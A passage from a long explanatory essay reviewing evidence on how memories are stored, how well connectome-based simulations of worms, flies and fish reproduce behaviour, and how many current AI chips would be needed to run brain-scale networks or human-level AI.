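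The cells still learned to pause at the right time. *Encoding Temporal Features of Skilled Movements* reports that the pause was deepest 75 milliseconds before the climbing-fibre signal was due, whichever interval the researchers used in training. The cells also kept this timing when the researchers blocked nearby inhibitory neurons. In later experiments, Johansson traced the start of the pause to a receptor called mGluR7 and much of the pause itself to a family of potassium channels. He suggests that the cell learns an interval by selecting, from a limited set of regulatory proteins, those that make this chain of reactions take the right amount of time.

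This is strong evidence that learning can involve more than a change in synaptic strength, but the memory may still be in the synapse. In *A biochemical mechanism for time-encoding memory formation within individual synapses*, Mandwal, Orlandi and colleagues (2021) modeled a Purkinje cell whose synapses each store the interval in their own chemistry. In this model, the memory is both molecular and synaptic, and a synapse has a delay as well as a weight.

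A program could reproduce the learned pause in a few operations, by looking up the delay when the triggering input arrives and scheduling the pause. It wouldn't have to simulate the proteins that measure the delay in a living cell.

### Fear memories that survive without stronger synapses

*Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience* gives more weight to studies of how memories persist, especially one by Ryan and colleagues in 2015. They altered mice so that neurons in the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus, would become sensitive to light if they were active during training. They then gave the mice electric shocks in a particular box. Immediately afterwards, they injected some with anisomycin, a drug that stops cells from making proteins, and the rest with salt water.

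A day later, the untreated mice froze in fear when they returned to the box, while the drugged mice froze much less. The engram cells of the untreated mice had stronger synapses and more dendritic spines than neighbouring cells, but those of the drugged mice did not. On the second day the researchers put the mice in a different box and shone blue light on their engram cells. Both groups froze about equally. Mice that had never received a shock did not freeze, so the light itself wasn't frightening them. On the third day, back in the original box, the drugged mice still behaved as if they had forgotten.

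The drugged mice had apparently kept the memory without the synaptic strengthening that is thought to store it. But Ryan and colleagues also found that, with or without the drug, engram cells in the dentate gyrus were more likely to connect to engram cells in the next region, CA3, than to other cells there. *What is memory?*, a review from 2016, therefore suggests that the pattern of connections stores the memory and that synaptic strength makes it retrievable. *Silent memory engrams as the basis for retrograde amnesia* (Roy, Muralidhar and colleagues, 2018) calls engrams like these silent, because light can trigger full recall when natural cues cannot.

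If this explanation is correct, the experiment is encouraging for efforts to read memories from a connectome, because it is easier to see in an image whether two neurons connect than how strongly they do. The engram cells may also have kept some lasting chemical change that the drug failed to prevent, so the experiment does not exclude molecular storage, but it gives no particular reason to believe in such a change.

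### Changes to a whole cell

Learning can also change how readily a neuron fires in response to any input. This is called intrinsic plasticity, and it may involve changes to ion channels throughout the cell. It also influences which cells take part in a memory. The review *Engram cell vulnerability in neurodegeneration* reports that neurons that are already more excitable are more likely to join an engram.

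One startling experiment on molecular memory seems to involve intrinsic plasticity. Bédécarrats, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *RNA from Trained Aplysia Can Induce an Epigenetic Engram for Long-Term Sensitization*, gave sea slugs electric shocks to the tail on two consecutive days. A light touch then made the slugs withdraw their siphon (a spout used to expel water) for an average of 56 seconds, compared with about one second in untrained animals. The researchers extracted RNA, the molecule that cells copy from DNA, from the nervous systems of both groups and injected it into slugs that had never been shocked. A day later, the seven slugs given RNA from trained donors withdrew their siphon for an average of 38 seconds, compared with 5.4 seconds for the seven given RNA from untrained donors.

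The effect disappeared when the researchers also injected a drug that blocks DNA methylation, a chemical marking of DNA that affects which genes are active. They then applied the RNA to neurons in a dish. Sensory neurons treated with RNA from trained slugs fired 57 per cent more spikes than before in response to the same current, while those treated with RNA from untrained slugs fired 36 per cent fewer. Motor neurons did not respond differently to the two kinds of RNA. The effect on synapses was weak. Five of 32 grew by more than 150 per cent, but the average change did not differ significantly from that in the other groups.

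*Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* calls this the strongest challenge so far to the synaptic theory. But the groups were small, and several laboratories had failed to reproduce similar claims about memory transfer in the 1960s. A more serious problem is that the memory tested was sensitisation, a general increase in an animal's reaction to touch. A substance that makes sensory neurons more excitable could produce it without carrying any record of what happened. Carney (2018), in *An Emerging Role for RNA in a Memory-Like Behavioral Effect in Aplysia*, uses the more careful term "memory-like". A much better test would be to train donors on two different associations and see whether each recipient acquired the one its donor had learned.

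Cells outside the nervous system can also keep some record of the past. People and animals remember better when they space out their learning than when they cram. *The massed-spaced learning effect in non-neural human cells* (Kukushkin, Carney and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar effect in two lines of cultured human cells, one of them from the kidney. The researchers gave the cells pulses of chemicals that activate some of the same pathways as learning does in neurons. They had linked the gene for a light-emitting enzyme to a genetic switch involved in memory formation, and they used the amount of enzyme the cells produced as a stand-in for memory. Four spaced pulses produced a stronger and longer-lasting response than one continuous pulse of the same total length.

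Quanta Magazine's *What Can a Cell Remember?* (2025) places the result among other work on learning in single cells. The result shows that machinery inside an ordinary cell can distinguish between patterns in time and respond differently for hours afterwards. It doesn't show that a cell can store a fact, because the cells only made more or less of one enzyme. Even that response may need very little machinery, since *Engineering Basal Cognition* presents minimal genetic circuits for the same spacing effect. A simulated neuron could include such a circuit with a handful of extra variables. The result is also compatible with the synaptic theory, because the same chemistry in a neuron may help determine which synaptic changes last.

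### What neuroscientists believe

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed neuroscientists between August and October 2024. They received responses from 33 researchers who had published on engrams and related subjects (a response rate of 12.1 per cent) and from 279 people listed in the programmes of a large conference on computational neuroscience (7.3 per cent). About three-quarters of those who began the survey finished it.

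The researchers asked participants whether long-term memory consists primarily of lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths, rather than molecular or subcellular details, and 70.5 per cent agreed. A smaller share, 45.6 per cent, agreed that someone could, in principle, read a specific memory, such as a route through a maze, from a static snapshot of a brain that included its molecules, while 32.1 per cent disagreed. When asked what else might be necessary, 46.5 per cent chose recordings of the brain's changing activity.

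Participants also estimated the probability that a brain would retain enough information to decode at least some memories after aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, which fixes brain tissue chemically and then stores it at low temperature. The median answer was 41 per cent, but answers clustered around 10 per cent and 75 per cent, so few participants may have held a view near the median. The median was 30 per cent among engram experts and 50 per cent among the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

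The median probability was 40 per cent that a whole brain emulation could reproduce an animal's long-term memories from preserved structure and general data about its species. It rose to 62 per cent if the builders also had recordings from that animal's own brain cells. The median participant gave even odds of a human brain emulation by about 2125.

The survey is a useful check on claims of consensus, but the low response rates make the exact percentages unreliable. One author works for a brain preservation organisation and another runs a company that offers to preserve people after death, so both have an interest in the subject.

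A majority of participants thought that reading a memory would require measuring the types and locations of at least some individual biomolecules. This is compatible with their support for the synaptic theory, because a synapse's strength depends on molecular details such as the number of receptors in its membrane. Memories could therefore be stored in synapses and still be unreadable from a picture of the wiring alone.

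Aspirational Neuroscience, a group of neuroscientists, offers $100,000 to anyone who can decode one non-trivial memory from a static map of synaptic connections, according to the podcast Brain Inspired. Success would show that synapses store at least that memory.

### How much computation learning takes

A brain changes as it works, so a simulation has to include learning as well as signalling. Carlsmith estimates that a simple Hebbian rule takes 3 to 5 FLOPs per update. Three operations multiply the activity of the two neurons, multiply the result by a learning rate and add it to the weight. A reward signal and gradual forgetting add about two more. With one update for each spike in his estimate for synaptic signalling, learning takes between 3 × 10¹³ and 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, well within the range he gives for the signalling itself.

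The brain may learn by a more demanding method, such as gradient descent, which most AI systems use. In gradient descent, a program compares the network's output with the desired one, then works backwards to find how much each weight contributed to the error. Carlsmith assumes the backward calculation needs about as much computation as running the network forwards, so a network that learns needs about twice as much as a static one. Counting both passing the error back and calculating the change to each weight usually gives three times as much. Neuroscientists disagree about whether the brain does anything similar, but even a factor of three is small when the whole estimate covers four orders of magnitude.

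A synapse may also need more than one number. Marcus Benna and Stefano Fusi proposed a model in 2016 in which each synapse has several linked variables that change at different speeds. New experiences quickly alter the fast variables, while the slow ones protect old memories. Carlsmith allows perhaps 2 to 30 times as much computation for synapses of this kind. The upper end is probably too high if the program can update the slow variables less often. Suppose each variable changes half as fast as the one before and is updated half as often. The total computation is then 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on times that for the first variable, which is always less than double.

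The neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested to Carlsmith that the brain may tune its ion channels as well as its synapses. One way this could raise the total is by adding settings to adjust, since each stretch of dendrite has several types of channel. If there were ten adjustable channel settings for every synapse, a program with a Hebbian-style rule would have to update eleven numbers for each synapse instead of one. At 10¹⁵ synapses, one update per second and 5 FLOPs per update, that comes to 5.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, near the top of the synaptic range.

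The other increase could be larger. To learn good channel settings by gradient descent, a program would have to calculate how each setting affects the cell's voltage, so it could no longer treat the cell as a point neuron. Learning would then multiply the computation for a detailed model by two or three. The branched version of the Expressive Leaky Memory neuron needs about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for a whole brain, so learning would raise the total to 3 to 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. An engineer who only wanted a machine that learned as well as a person might avoid this increase by using a larger number of simple units with ordinary weights.

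### What molecular memory would change

If Gallistel is right, the brain may store far more information than its synapses can hold. If each of 10¹¹ neurons stored a megabyte in its molecules, the total would be 100,000 terabytes, compared with 100 to 1,000 terabytes for the synaptic weights at one byte each. A computer that could hold the weights might have far too little memory to emulate the brain.

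The number of operations per second needn't rise much, because a stored fact takes no arithmetic until something uses it. If every neuron used 100 of its stored numbers each second, at 10 FLOPs each time, the brain would need an extra 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, a tenth of Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵. The number would rise substantially if the molecules also did a great deal of calculating. Some theorists have proposed that RNA could do this, but none of the four experiments provides evidence of enough calculation to overturn the estimate.

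Scanning a brain would be much harder if memory were stored inside cells. An electron microscope can show where the synapses are, but not the sequence of an RNA molecule or the chemical marks on a cell's DNA. Chemical preservation may keep much of this information in place, as Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues expect, but someone would still have to read it in billions of cells.

Molecular memory might matter even to engineers who train AI systems and have no brain to scan. A cell that could store a fact after one experience and retrieve it later would learn differently from a network that adjusts its weights a little at a time, and this difference might partly explain why people need fewer examples than AI systems do. But conventional computers already have memory that a program can write to once and read at any time. To imitate the cell's ability, engineers would need a learning method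 that determines what to store and when to retrieve it, which more chips would not provide.

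## What simulations built from wiring diagrams reproduce

The most direct way to find out how much a wiring diagram leaves out is to build a working model from one and compare it with the animal. If the builders adjusted the model until it behaved like the animal, its behaviour is weak evidence that the wiring is enough. The evidence is much stronger if they fitted very little and the model still predicts experiments it was not fitted to.

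### The worm

Biologists mapped the wiring of *C. elegans* in 1986, but as of 2020 nobody had a simulation that behaved like the worm across a range of situations (Carlsmith, 2020). *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviews the main attempts.

OpenWorm, a community project that began in 2011, set out to simulate the worm from its ion channels to its crawling body. *OpenWorm* (Sarma and colleagues, 2018) describes how the project joins a model of the neurons to a model of the body moving through fluid or gel. But biologists had made electrical recordings of only a few of the worm's ion channels, so the project borrowed values from related channels in other species. Signals ran only from the neurons to the muscles, so the simulated worm could not react to its surroundings. It can crawl, but it can't yet follow a chemical trail, find a comfortable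 temperature or learn.

A newer model, BAAIWorm, does react to its surroundings. Zhao and colleagues (2024) simulated 136 neurons in fine detail, with 14 types of ion channel, and connected them according to the worm's wiring diagram. They matched five neurons to electrical recordings and gave the others values based on which of these five they resembled in function. A computer then adjusted the synapses until pairs of simulated neurons were active together about as often as in recordings from real worms. When attached to a simulated body with 96 muscles, the network moves it towards an attractive chemical in a realistic zigzag. This is progress, but the model reproduces only one behaviour, includes less than half of the worm's neurons and needed a lot of fitting.

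Worm simulations are limited by missing data rather than computing power, since ordinary consumer hardware can run one. For most of the neurons, nobody has measured the properties of the ion channels or the strength and speed of the synapses. Recordings cover only part of the nervous system. In one of the larger sets, Atanas and colleagues (2023) followed about 150 neurons in the heads of about 60 worms, at fewer than two images per second. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no simulation includes neuropeptides, although Randi's signal map shows that they matter. Pooling data from many worms is also risky, because as many as 40 to 50 per cent of the synaptic connections can differ between worms of the same age and sex.

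Simeon and colleagues (2024) trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, without using the connectome or any other biological detail. The networks could predict the worms' neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. The error fell as they added data, and extrapolating that trend suggests that predicting about two minutes of activity would take recordings from more than 8,000 worms. Haspel and colleagues (2023) proposed instead to stimulate the neurons systematically and measure how each one responds to its inputs, which they expect to take thousands of hours of experiments.

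### A spiking model of the whole fly brain

A very simple model of the fruit fly's brain, which has over 400 times as many neurons as the worm has, has done surprisingly well. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated 127,400 neurons. The map supplied the connections and the number of synapses in each. The researchers used existing software predictions of which neurotransmitter each neuron releases to decide whether it excites or inhibits others. They treated all neurons as identical point neurons, with a resting voltage, firing threshold and other properties taken from earlier research.

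The only number left to fit was how strongly a single synapse affects the next cell. The researchers chose it so that when the fly's sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, a motor neuron called MN9 fired at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate. MN9 helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube.

With the real wiring, activating the sugar neurons in this way made MN9 fire in every simulation. When the researchers randomly shuffled the connection strengths, MN9 fired in only 1 of 100 simulations. The result therefore depended on the fly's actual wiring and not just on the fitted number.

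The largest test involved 106 types of neuron in the feeding region. The researchers engineered flies so that light would activate one type at a time, and watched whether the proboscis moved. The model predicted movement for 11 types, and ten of them produced it. It predicted no movement for the other 95, but four of those produced it. The model was therefore right for 95 per cent of the types, but predicting no movement every time would have been right for 87 per cent, because only 14 types moved the proboscis. The model's more impressive result is that it found ten of those 14 with only one false alarm. Across all 164 predictions the researchers tested, 91 per cent were right, or 84 per cent excluding this experiment.

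Some of the model's correct predictions were unexpected. Researchers had thought that a group of taste neurons known as Ir94e attracted flies to low concentrations of salt. In the model these neurons inhibited feeding, and experiments on real flies confirmed it. The model also correctly predicted that one group of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae would barely activate a cell involved in grooming, despite having 78 synapses onto it. In the model, three inhibitory neurons cancel the signal, so nobody could have predicted the weak response from the direct connection alone.

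Activating a neuron called Phantom makes a real fly extend its proboscis but has no such effect in the model. Phantom probably works by silencing another inhibitory neuron, which would stop that neuron from suppressing the cells that drive feeding. This can't happen in the model, because every neuron is silent until something excites it, so there is no inhibition to remove. The model's prediction for a neuron called Usnea was also wrong. When the researchers blocked a gene that Usnea needs to process neuropeptides, flies responded as if the whole neuron were silent. The model leaves out neuropeptides, gap junctions and internal states such as hunger.

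Shiu and colleagues don't expect the model to predict exact firing rates, and they mostly tested short pathways from a sense organ to a movement. Even the strongest sugar signal activated only 455 neurons, less than half a per cent of the total. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that nobody has yet simulated a whole fly brain with normal background activity in all its neurons. The results support using point neurons to trace which cells drive a reflex, but they don't show that such a model could reproduce foraging, courtship or memory of where food was found.

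### A visual system trained on a task

A wiring diagram doesn't show how quickly each neuron responds or how strong its synapses are. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) estimated these values by training a simulation of the circuit to detect motion. They reasoned that if the circuit exists to detect motion, values that make the simulation good at it should resemble the real ones.

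The fly's visual system repeats nearly the same circuit for each point in the field of view. The researchers therefore combined maps of small regions into one circuit and repeated it 721 times, giving 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections. They assumed that all neurons of the same type were alike, and inferred from gene activity whether each type of connection was excitatory or inhibitory. This left only 734 unknown numbers, compared with well over a million for a network with unknown wiring. They then trained the network to estimate the direction and speed of movement in film clips, using the same methods as AI developers. The training used no recordings of neural activity.

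They repeated the training 50 times from different starting points and compared the ten best networks with the findings of 26 earlier studies. For 32 cell types, experimenters already knew whether the cells respond more strongly to increases or decreases in light. The median prediction of the ten networks was right for all 32. The networks also identified T4 and T5, the fly's two well-known families of motion detectors. With the same wiring and signs but random values for the unknown numbers, networks still predicted the responses to light and dark well, but they predicted the direction of motion poorly, so predicting direction also required the right values.

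The 50 networks had the same wiring and were trained on the same task, but they did not all settle on the same solution. A cell type called T4c responds to upward motion in real flies, and it did so in the group of networks with the lowest average error, 5.297. In another group, whose average error was less than half a per cent higher at 5.316, T4c responded to downward motion. Two other cell types in that group had swapped their preferences for light and dark, which reversed T4c's preferred direction. One measurement of T4c in a real fly would be enough to reject the wrong group, and this would also correct the model's account of the other two cell types.

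To find out when this method should work, Lappalainen and colleagues applied it to artificial networks whose settings they already knew. They kept only the wiring of each network, trained a new copy on the same task and compared the activity of individual units. The median correlation was 0.85 when the original had 10 per cent of the possible connections, but 0.38 when it had 80 per cent, because a dense network has many more ways to do the task. Adding rough estimates of the connection strengths raised the correlation above 0.9 in both cases. These results are encouraging because real brains are very sparse, with only about 0.01 per cent of possible pairs connected in the fly. But the method still needs a task, and nobody can write down a single task for a whole brain.

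### Flies with virtual bodies

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems announced that it had connected a simulated fly brain to a virtual body. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* quotes co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross, who called it the first embodied whole-brain emulation to produce several behaviours. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the brain was the model Shiu and colleagues had already published, and that the company had not released the new link between brain and body. Shiu is now a senior scientist at Eon and co-wrote the *State of Brain Emulation Report*.

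Digitaltoo's *La mosca virtual con cerebro real* (2026) describes the link. Every 15 milliseconds, the program converts events such as contact with food into input for the matching sensory neurons, then reads the activity of a few output neurons, which control turning, forward speed and the proboscis. These outputs don't specify how each leg should move. In a real fly, the ventral nerve cord, its equivalent of a spinal cord, does much of the leg coordination, but the map this model is built from covers only the brain. Some other software must therefore be moving the legs.

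Lifelike movement is also possible without a connectome. Vaxenburg and colleagues (2025) trained an ordinary artificial network to control a virtual fly, and it reproduced the walking and flight of real flies, including rapid turns. A video of a virtual fly walking to its food therefore can't show that the wiring produced the behaviour. A better test would be to shuffle the connections, as Shiu and colleagues did, and see whether the fly still found the food. Futurism also reports that the published model predicted the simulated fly's movements with 95 per cent accuracy. That model had no body, and the figure probably comes from the experiment on 106 types of neuron.

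Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* describes a newer map, which covers a male fly's brain and nerve cord and contains about 166,000 neurons. Its release prompted many online videos in which virtual flies played computer games or traded cryptocurrency. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined those whose code he could find. He concluded that "we have not uploaded flies" and that most of them do not show a complete loop from sensation to movement. The fly that played the rhythm game Beat Saber had been overtrained on one song, made little use of what it saw and could not play other songs.

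### Zebrafish and mice

A larval zebrafish has about 100,000 neurons and a transparent head, so researchers can record most of its brain at once. They do not yet have a finished connectome, but Vishwanathan and colleagues (2024) mapped about 3,000 neurons in the brainstem, including those that hold the eyes steady. A very simple model they built from the number of synapses between neurons correctly predicted how strongly different groups of cells respond to eye position, as measured in 20 other fish.

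Other zebrafish models don't use a wiring diagram. Immer and colleagues (2025) trained a network on about two hours of video of one fish's brain activity. The network could predict the activity that came next, but was much less successful further ahead. Researchers expect to complete the same fish's connectome soon, which will let them test how much the wiring improves the predictions.

The largest detailed map of a mouse's brain wiring covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2 per cent of the brain. The MICrONS project published it in 2025, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, along with recordings from the same animal. People have checked the tracing of only a small fraction of the neurons, so builders of detailed models of mouse cortex use algorithms to fill in connections that nobody has mapped. Other groups have run simplified simulations approaching the scale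 of a human brain, which show how large a simulation computers can handle. Because these simulations don't use real wiring, they can't show whether it is enough.

The Decoder reports that Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years. Current mapping projects aim for ten cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3 per cent of a mouse's brain, so Eon would need to map a brain much faster or do without most of the map.

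### Different settings with the same result

Wiring leaves so much open partly because of degeneracy, in which different underlying settings produce similar behaviour. The classic demonstration concerns the crustacean stomatogastric ganglion, where three types of neuron fire in turn to produce a rhythm in the stomach. *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (Prinz, Bucher and Marder, 2004) simulated over 20 million versions of a three-cell model of this circuit, all with the same wiring but with different strengths of synapses and membrane currents. Very different combinations of these strengths produced almost the same rhythm.

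Later studies of such models found the same thing. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* describes model circuits that had very similar rhythms even though seven of their 15 settings varied across more than 94 per cent of the allowed range.

If many combinations of settings produce the rhythm, a modeller may be able to emulate the circuit without measuring every channel and synapse exactly. But many other combinations don't produce it, so the wiring alone doesn't determine what the circuit does. *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics* reports that neural systems can tolerate some changes and be highly sensitive to others. A value that works in one combination may fail in another, so a modeller who averages measurements from many animals could end up with a circuit unlike any of theirs.

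Matching the rhythm also doesn't show that a model has the right settings. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* explains that circuits with the same output can respond differently to a disturbance such as an injected current. A model indistinguishable from the animal under normal conditions might therefore fail to reproduce the animal's response to heat or a drug.

A circuit's behavior may be most sensitive to properties that a connectome doesn't show. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* finds that in a model of this circuit, the rhythm survives changes in the synapses better than changes in the cells' own membrane currents. Electron microscopy shows synapses but generally not which channels a membrane contains. This may help explain why the fly model did well on feeding reflexes, where a signal mostly passes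 from one cell to the next. A circuit that generates its own rhythm depends more on the properties of its cells, and the fly model gives every cell the same properties.

### What a mammalian brain would need

Zanichelli and colleagues use "emulation" more strictly than most companies do. A simulation only has to produce the same outputs as the brain, but an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. They compare a simulation to a language model trained on someone's diary, which might imitate the writer's style very well but would probably make up an answer about a childhood event the diary didn't mention. An emulation would have the memory, or would report that it had none.

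According to the report, the main hardware bottlenecks in simulating a mouse brain would be memory and the connections between chips, rather than computing power. By its estimates, each neuron takes 0.3 million FLOP/s if modelled as a point, or 4 million if modelled with five compartments, and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. For 70 million neurons, that comes to between 2 × 10¹³ and 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and one to two terabytes. A single Nvidia Blackwell Ultra chip can do the arithmetic fast enough, but it has only 288 gigabytes of memory, so the model would have to be spread over four to eight chips, which would have to exchange spikes quickly.

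Collecting the data would be far harder. Images of a whole mouse brain at a resolution of ten nanometres would take up about an exabyte, or a million terabytes, and a human brain would need at least 2,000 times as much. The cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the worm to about $100 for zebrafish larvae. At $100 per neuron, a mouse brain would cost about $7 billion, and mouse neurons are larger and harder to trace. The images would also lack most of the molecular details the model needs.

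Recording the activity of a whole mammalian brain may remain physically impossible for a long time. The largest recordings from mice cover about a million neurons, a little over 1 per cent of the brain, at two images per second, which is too slow to catch individual spikes. No one has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once while distinguishing each cell. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore recommend learning how structure relates to function in worms, fish and flies, where researchers can measure both, and applying the findings to mammals. Those findings might not transfer well, because the worm in particular has many neurons that don't fire spikes.

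The connectome can at least reduce the number of experiments. Pospisil and colleagues (2024), in *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome*, want to measure how strongly each neuron in the fly affects the others. Testing every pair would be impractical, but neurons without a synapse between them probably have little direct effect on each other. Leaving those pairs out reduces the number to test by a factor of about 10,000. This approach would miss neurons that communicate only by releasing peptides, and the experiments on worms suggest these are too common to ignore.

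Builders would also need a way to tell whether they had succeeded, and the field has no agreed standard for this. Zanichelli and colleagues want models tested not only on how well they predict neural activity, but also on behaviour in a body and responses to deliberate interference, such as silencing a cell. Degeneracy makes the interference tests especially important, because they can distinguish models that otherwise look the same.

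### Emulation and AI that does not copy a brain

If a fly model built from point neurons passed tests like these over a wide range of behaviour, it would be good evidence that an emulation can leave out most of what happens inside a neuron. The lower estimates of the computation in a human brain would then look more plausible. If the model kept failing even after researchers had measured the fly's synapses and channels properly, they would have reason to add dendrites, peptides or glia, which would require more computation. Nobody has yet had the data to build a worm emulation, so its absence does not count as a failure of this kind.

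AI developers avoid most of these problems because training only has to find settings that do the job, not the settings a particular animal has. For example, the networks in which T4c responded to downward motion were wrong as models of the fly's visual system, but they detected motion almost as well as the correct ones. The error would hardly have mattered to an engineer who wanted a motion detector.

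## What existing chips can run

Nvidia's H100, a common chip in AI data centres, is a convenient unit for converting estimates of the brain's computation into a number of chips. According to Nvidia's specifications, it performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, has 80 gigabytes of memory and reads 3.35 terabytes a second from it. The newer Blackwell Ultra performs about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, has 288 gigabytes of memory and reads 8 terabytes a second.

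### A network the size of a brain

Suppose an artificial network has one weight for each synapse in a human brain, 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ in all, and each weight takes one byte. The network needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central estimate, and must read one byte from memory each time a spike reaches a synapse, which happens 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ times a second.

| Task | Amount | H100s needed | Blackwell Ultras needed |
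|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 1 | fewer than 1 |
| Storing the weights | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ bytes | 1,250 to 12,500 | 350 to 3,500 |
| Reading the weights | 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ bytes per second | 3 to 300 | 1 to 125 |

One H100 could do the arithmetic, but storing the weights would take more than a thousand. Data centres already contain machines with that much memory. A pod of 256 of Google's TPUv7 chips has about 50 terabytes, according to *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, a collection of forum comments. Two such pods could hold the smaller network. Google also links up to 9,216 of these chips together. With the same memory per chip, they would have about 1,800 terabytes, enough for the larger network.

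The estimate that one chip can do the arithmetic is a best case, because an H100 reaches full speed only when it multiplies large, dense blocks of numbers. The brain's wiring is sparse, and most synapses are silent at any moment. A program that includes the missing and silent connections spends most of its time multiplying by zero, while skipping them requires fetching scattered numbers from memory, which these chips do slowly.

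Jacob Cannell, who has written at length about the efficiency of brains and chips, estimated how much computation the second kind of program would need in the discussion of Byrnes's post *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). Filling in the gaps in the cortex's wiring would turn 10¹⁴ synapses into at least 10¹⁵, and updating them all 100 times a second would take about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the full capacity of 100 H100s.

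### Many copies of one network

Cannell also answers the storage problem by having identical copies of the network share one set of stored weights. The 1,250 chips that store the network can together perform 1.25 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, enough to run 1,250 copies at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, so each copy costs about as much as one chip. The memory requirement therefore sets a minimum size for the installation but adds little to the cost of each copy.

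Sharing weights between copies also reduces the time each copy spends waiting for memory. An H100 can perform about 300 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. A single copy uses each weight for two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so the arithmetic circuits would be idle more than 99 per cent of the time. If the chip applies each weight to 150 copies before fetching the next one, it can run at full speed. Companies that serve language models save money this way by processing requests from many users together.

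Each copy still needs its own record of its neurons' activity. At one byte for each of 10¹¹ neurons, that takes 100 gigabytes, which is a thousandth of the memory needed for the weights but more than an H100's memory. The copies will also be thinking about different things, so a synapse that is active in one will usually be inactive in the others. A chip that applies each weight to all the copies does a lot of unnecessary arithmetic, which pushes the computation required towards Cannell's 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

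Learning is a bigger difficulty. If copies change their own weights as they gain experience, they stop being identical and each needs its own storage. Ten million H100s have 8 × 10¹⁷ bytes of memory in total, enough to hold only 800 to 8,000 separate brain-sized networks, even though they could do the arithmetic for ten million.

The copies could avoid most of this overhead by keeping the same weights and storing what they learn as written notes, or by each changing only a small part of the network. If a copy altered one weight in a thousand, its changes would take up about 100 gigabytes. The copies could also pool what they learn. A commenter on *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that models from the same family can exchange weight updates directly, so any improvement to one can be applied to all. People can't copy one another's synapses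 in this way. But pooling makes the copies more alike, which could be a disadvantage in research, where it helps to pursue different ideas.

### How many human equivalents

The table below shows how many human equivalents ten million H100s could run, where a human equivalent is a program that does as much as one human brain at normal speed. Ten million is a round number for illustration, and the results change in proportion to it. The calculation covers only arithmetic and assumes the necessary software exists.

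Chips rarely work at full speed, so the last column assumes 5 per cent of that. Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the cloud company Together AI, estimates in its *Research POV* (2025) that AI developers typically get about 20 per cent of a chip's potential during training and often less than 10 per cent during inference.

| FLOP/s for each human equivalent | Number at full use | Number at 5 per cent use |
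|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 1 billion | 50 million |
| 10¹⁵ | 10 million | 500,000 |
| 10¹⁷ | 100,000 | 5,000 |
| 10²¹ | 10 | fewer than 1 |

In the first two rows, existing chips could run far more artificial researchers than the thousands of people now working at the leading AI companies. The third row is borderline, because all ten million chips at 5 per cent use would run only about as many artificial researchers as there are human ones, and no single company owns all the chips. If the requirement were 10²¹ FLOP/s, the hardware assumption would fail completely. That figure comes from Dettmers's formula and from the largest network that imitates a single neuron, both of which probably overstate what a machine would need.

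The rows of the table differ by a factor of a hundred million, so an error in the number of chips makes little difference. If there were fifty million chips instead of ten million, every figure would be only five times as large.

### Could one gaming computer be enough?

Byrnes thinks the requirement is lower than most people suppose. He gives a 75 per cent chance that a gaming computer from January 2023, with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, could run a human-level AI at human speed. By human-level he means as good as the mathematician John von Neumann at inventing new science and technology. He also assumes that researchers have had about three years to make the method efficient, so the first human-level system might need much more powerful hardware.

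He starts from Carlsmith's count of spikes at synapses, uses the lower estimate of 10¹⁴ synapses, and allows one operation per spike. That gives at most 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, close to the graphics card's 8.3 × 10¹³. He suspects the true requirement is much lower, perhaps by a factor of 100, because programmers who understood how the brain learns could program that method directly on a chip without simulating neurons. He admits he has no justification for that factor.

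He gives the example of the Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990 that ran at about 3 megahertz. A program that imitated the console almost perfectly could barely run at full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC, which was a thousand times as fast. Less accurate programs had run the same games well on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s.

Byrnes also argues that the brain stores much less information than one would guess from its number of synapses. He estimates that GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, would compress to about 100 gigabytes and contains 100 times as much knowledge of grammar, celebrities, insects and so on as any person has. One person's knowledge of these things would therefore take up about one gigabyte. If a tenth of the cortex stores knowledge of this kind, the whole cortex stores about ten gigabytes, which the graphics card can read 100 times a second.

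In June 2024 Byrnes raised this limit to 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. He says the change makes little difference to his conclusion. But the card has only 24 gigabytes of memory. If the true amount is near the new limit, one card would not be enough, though two H100s would be.

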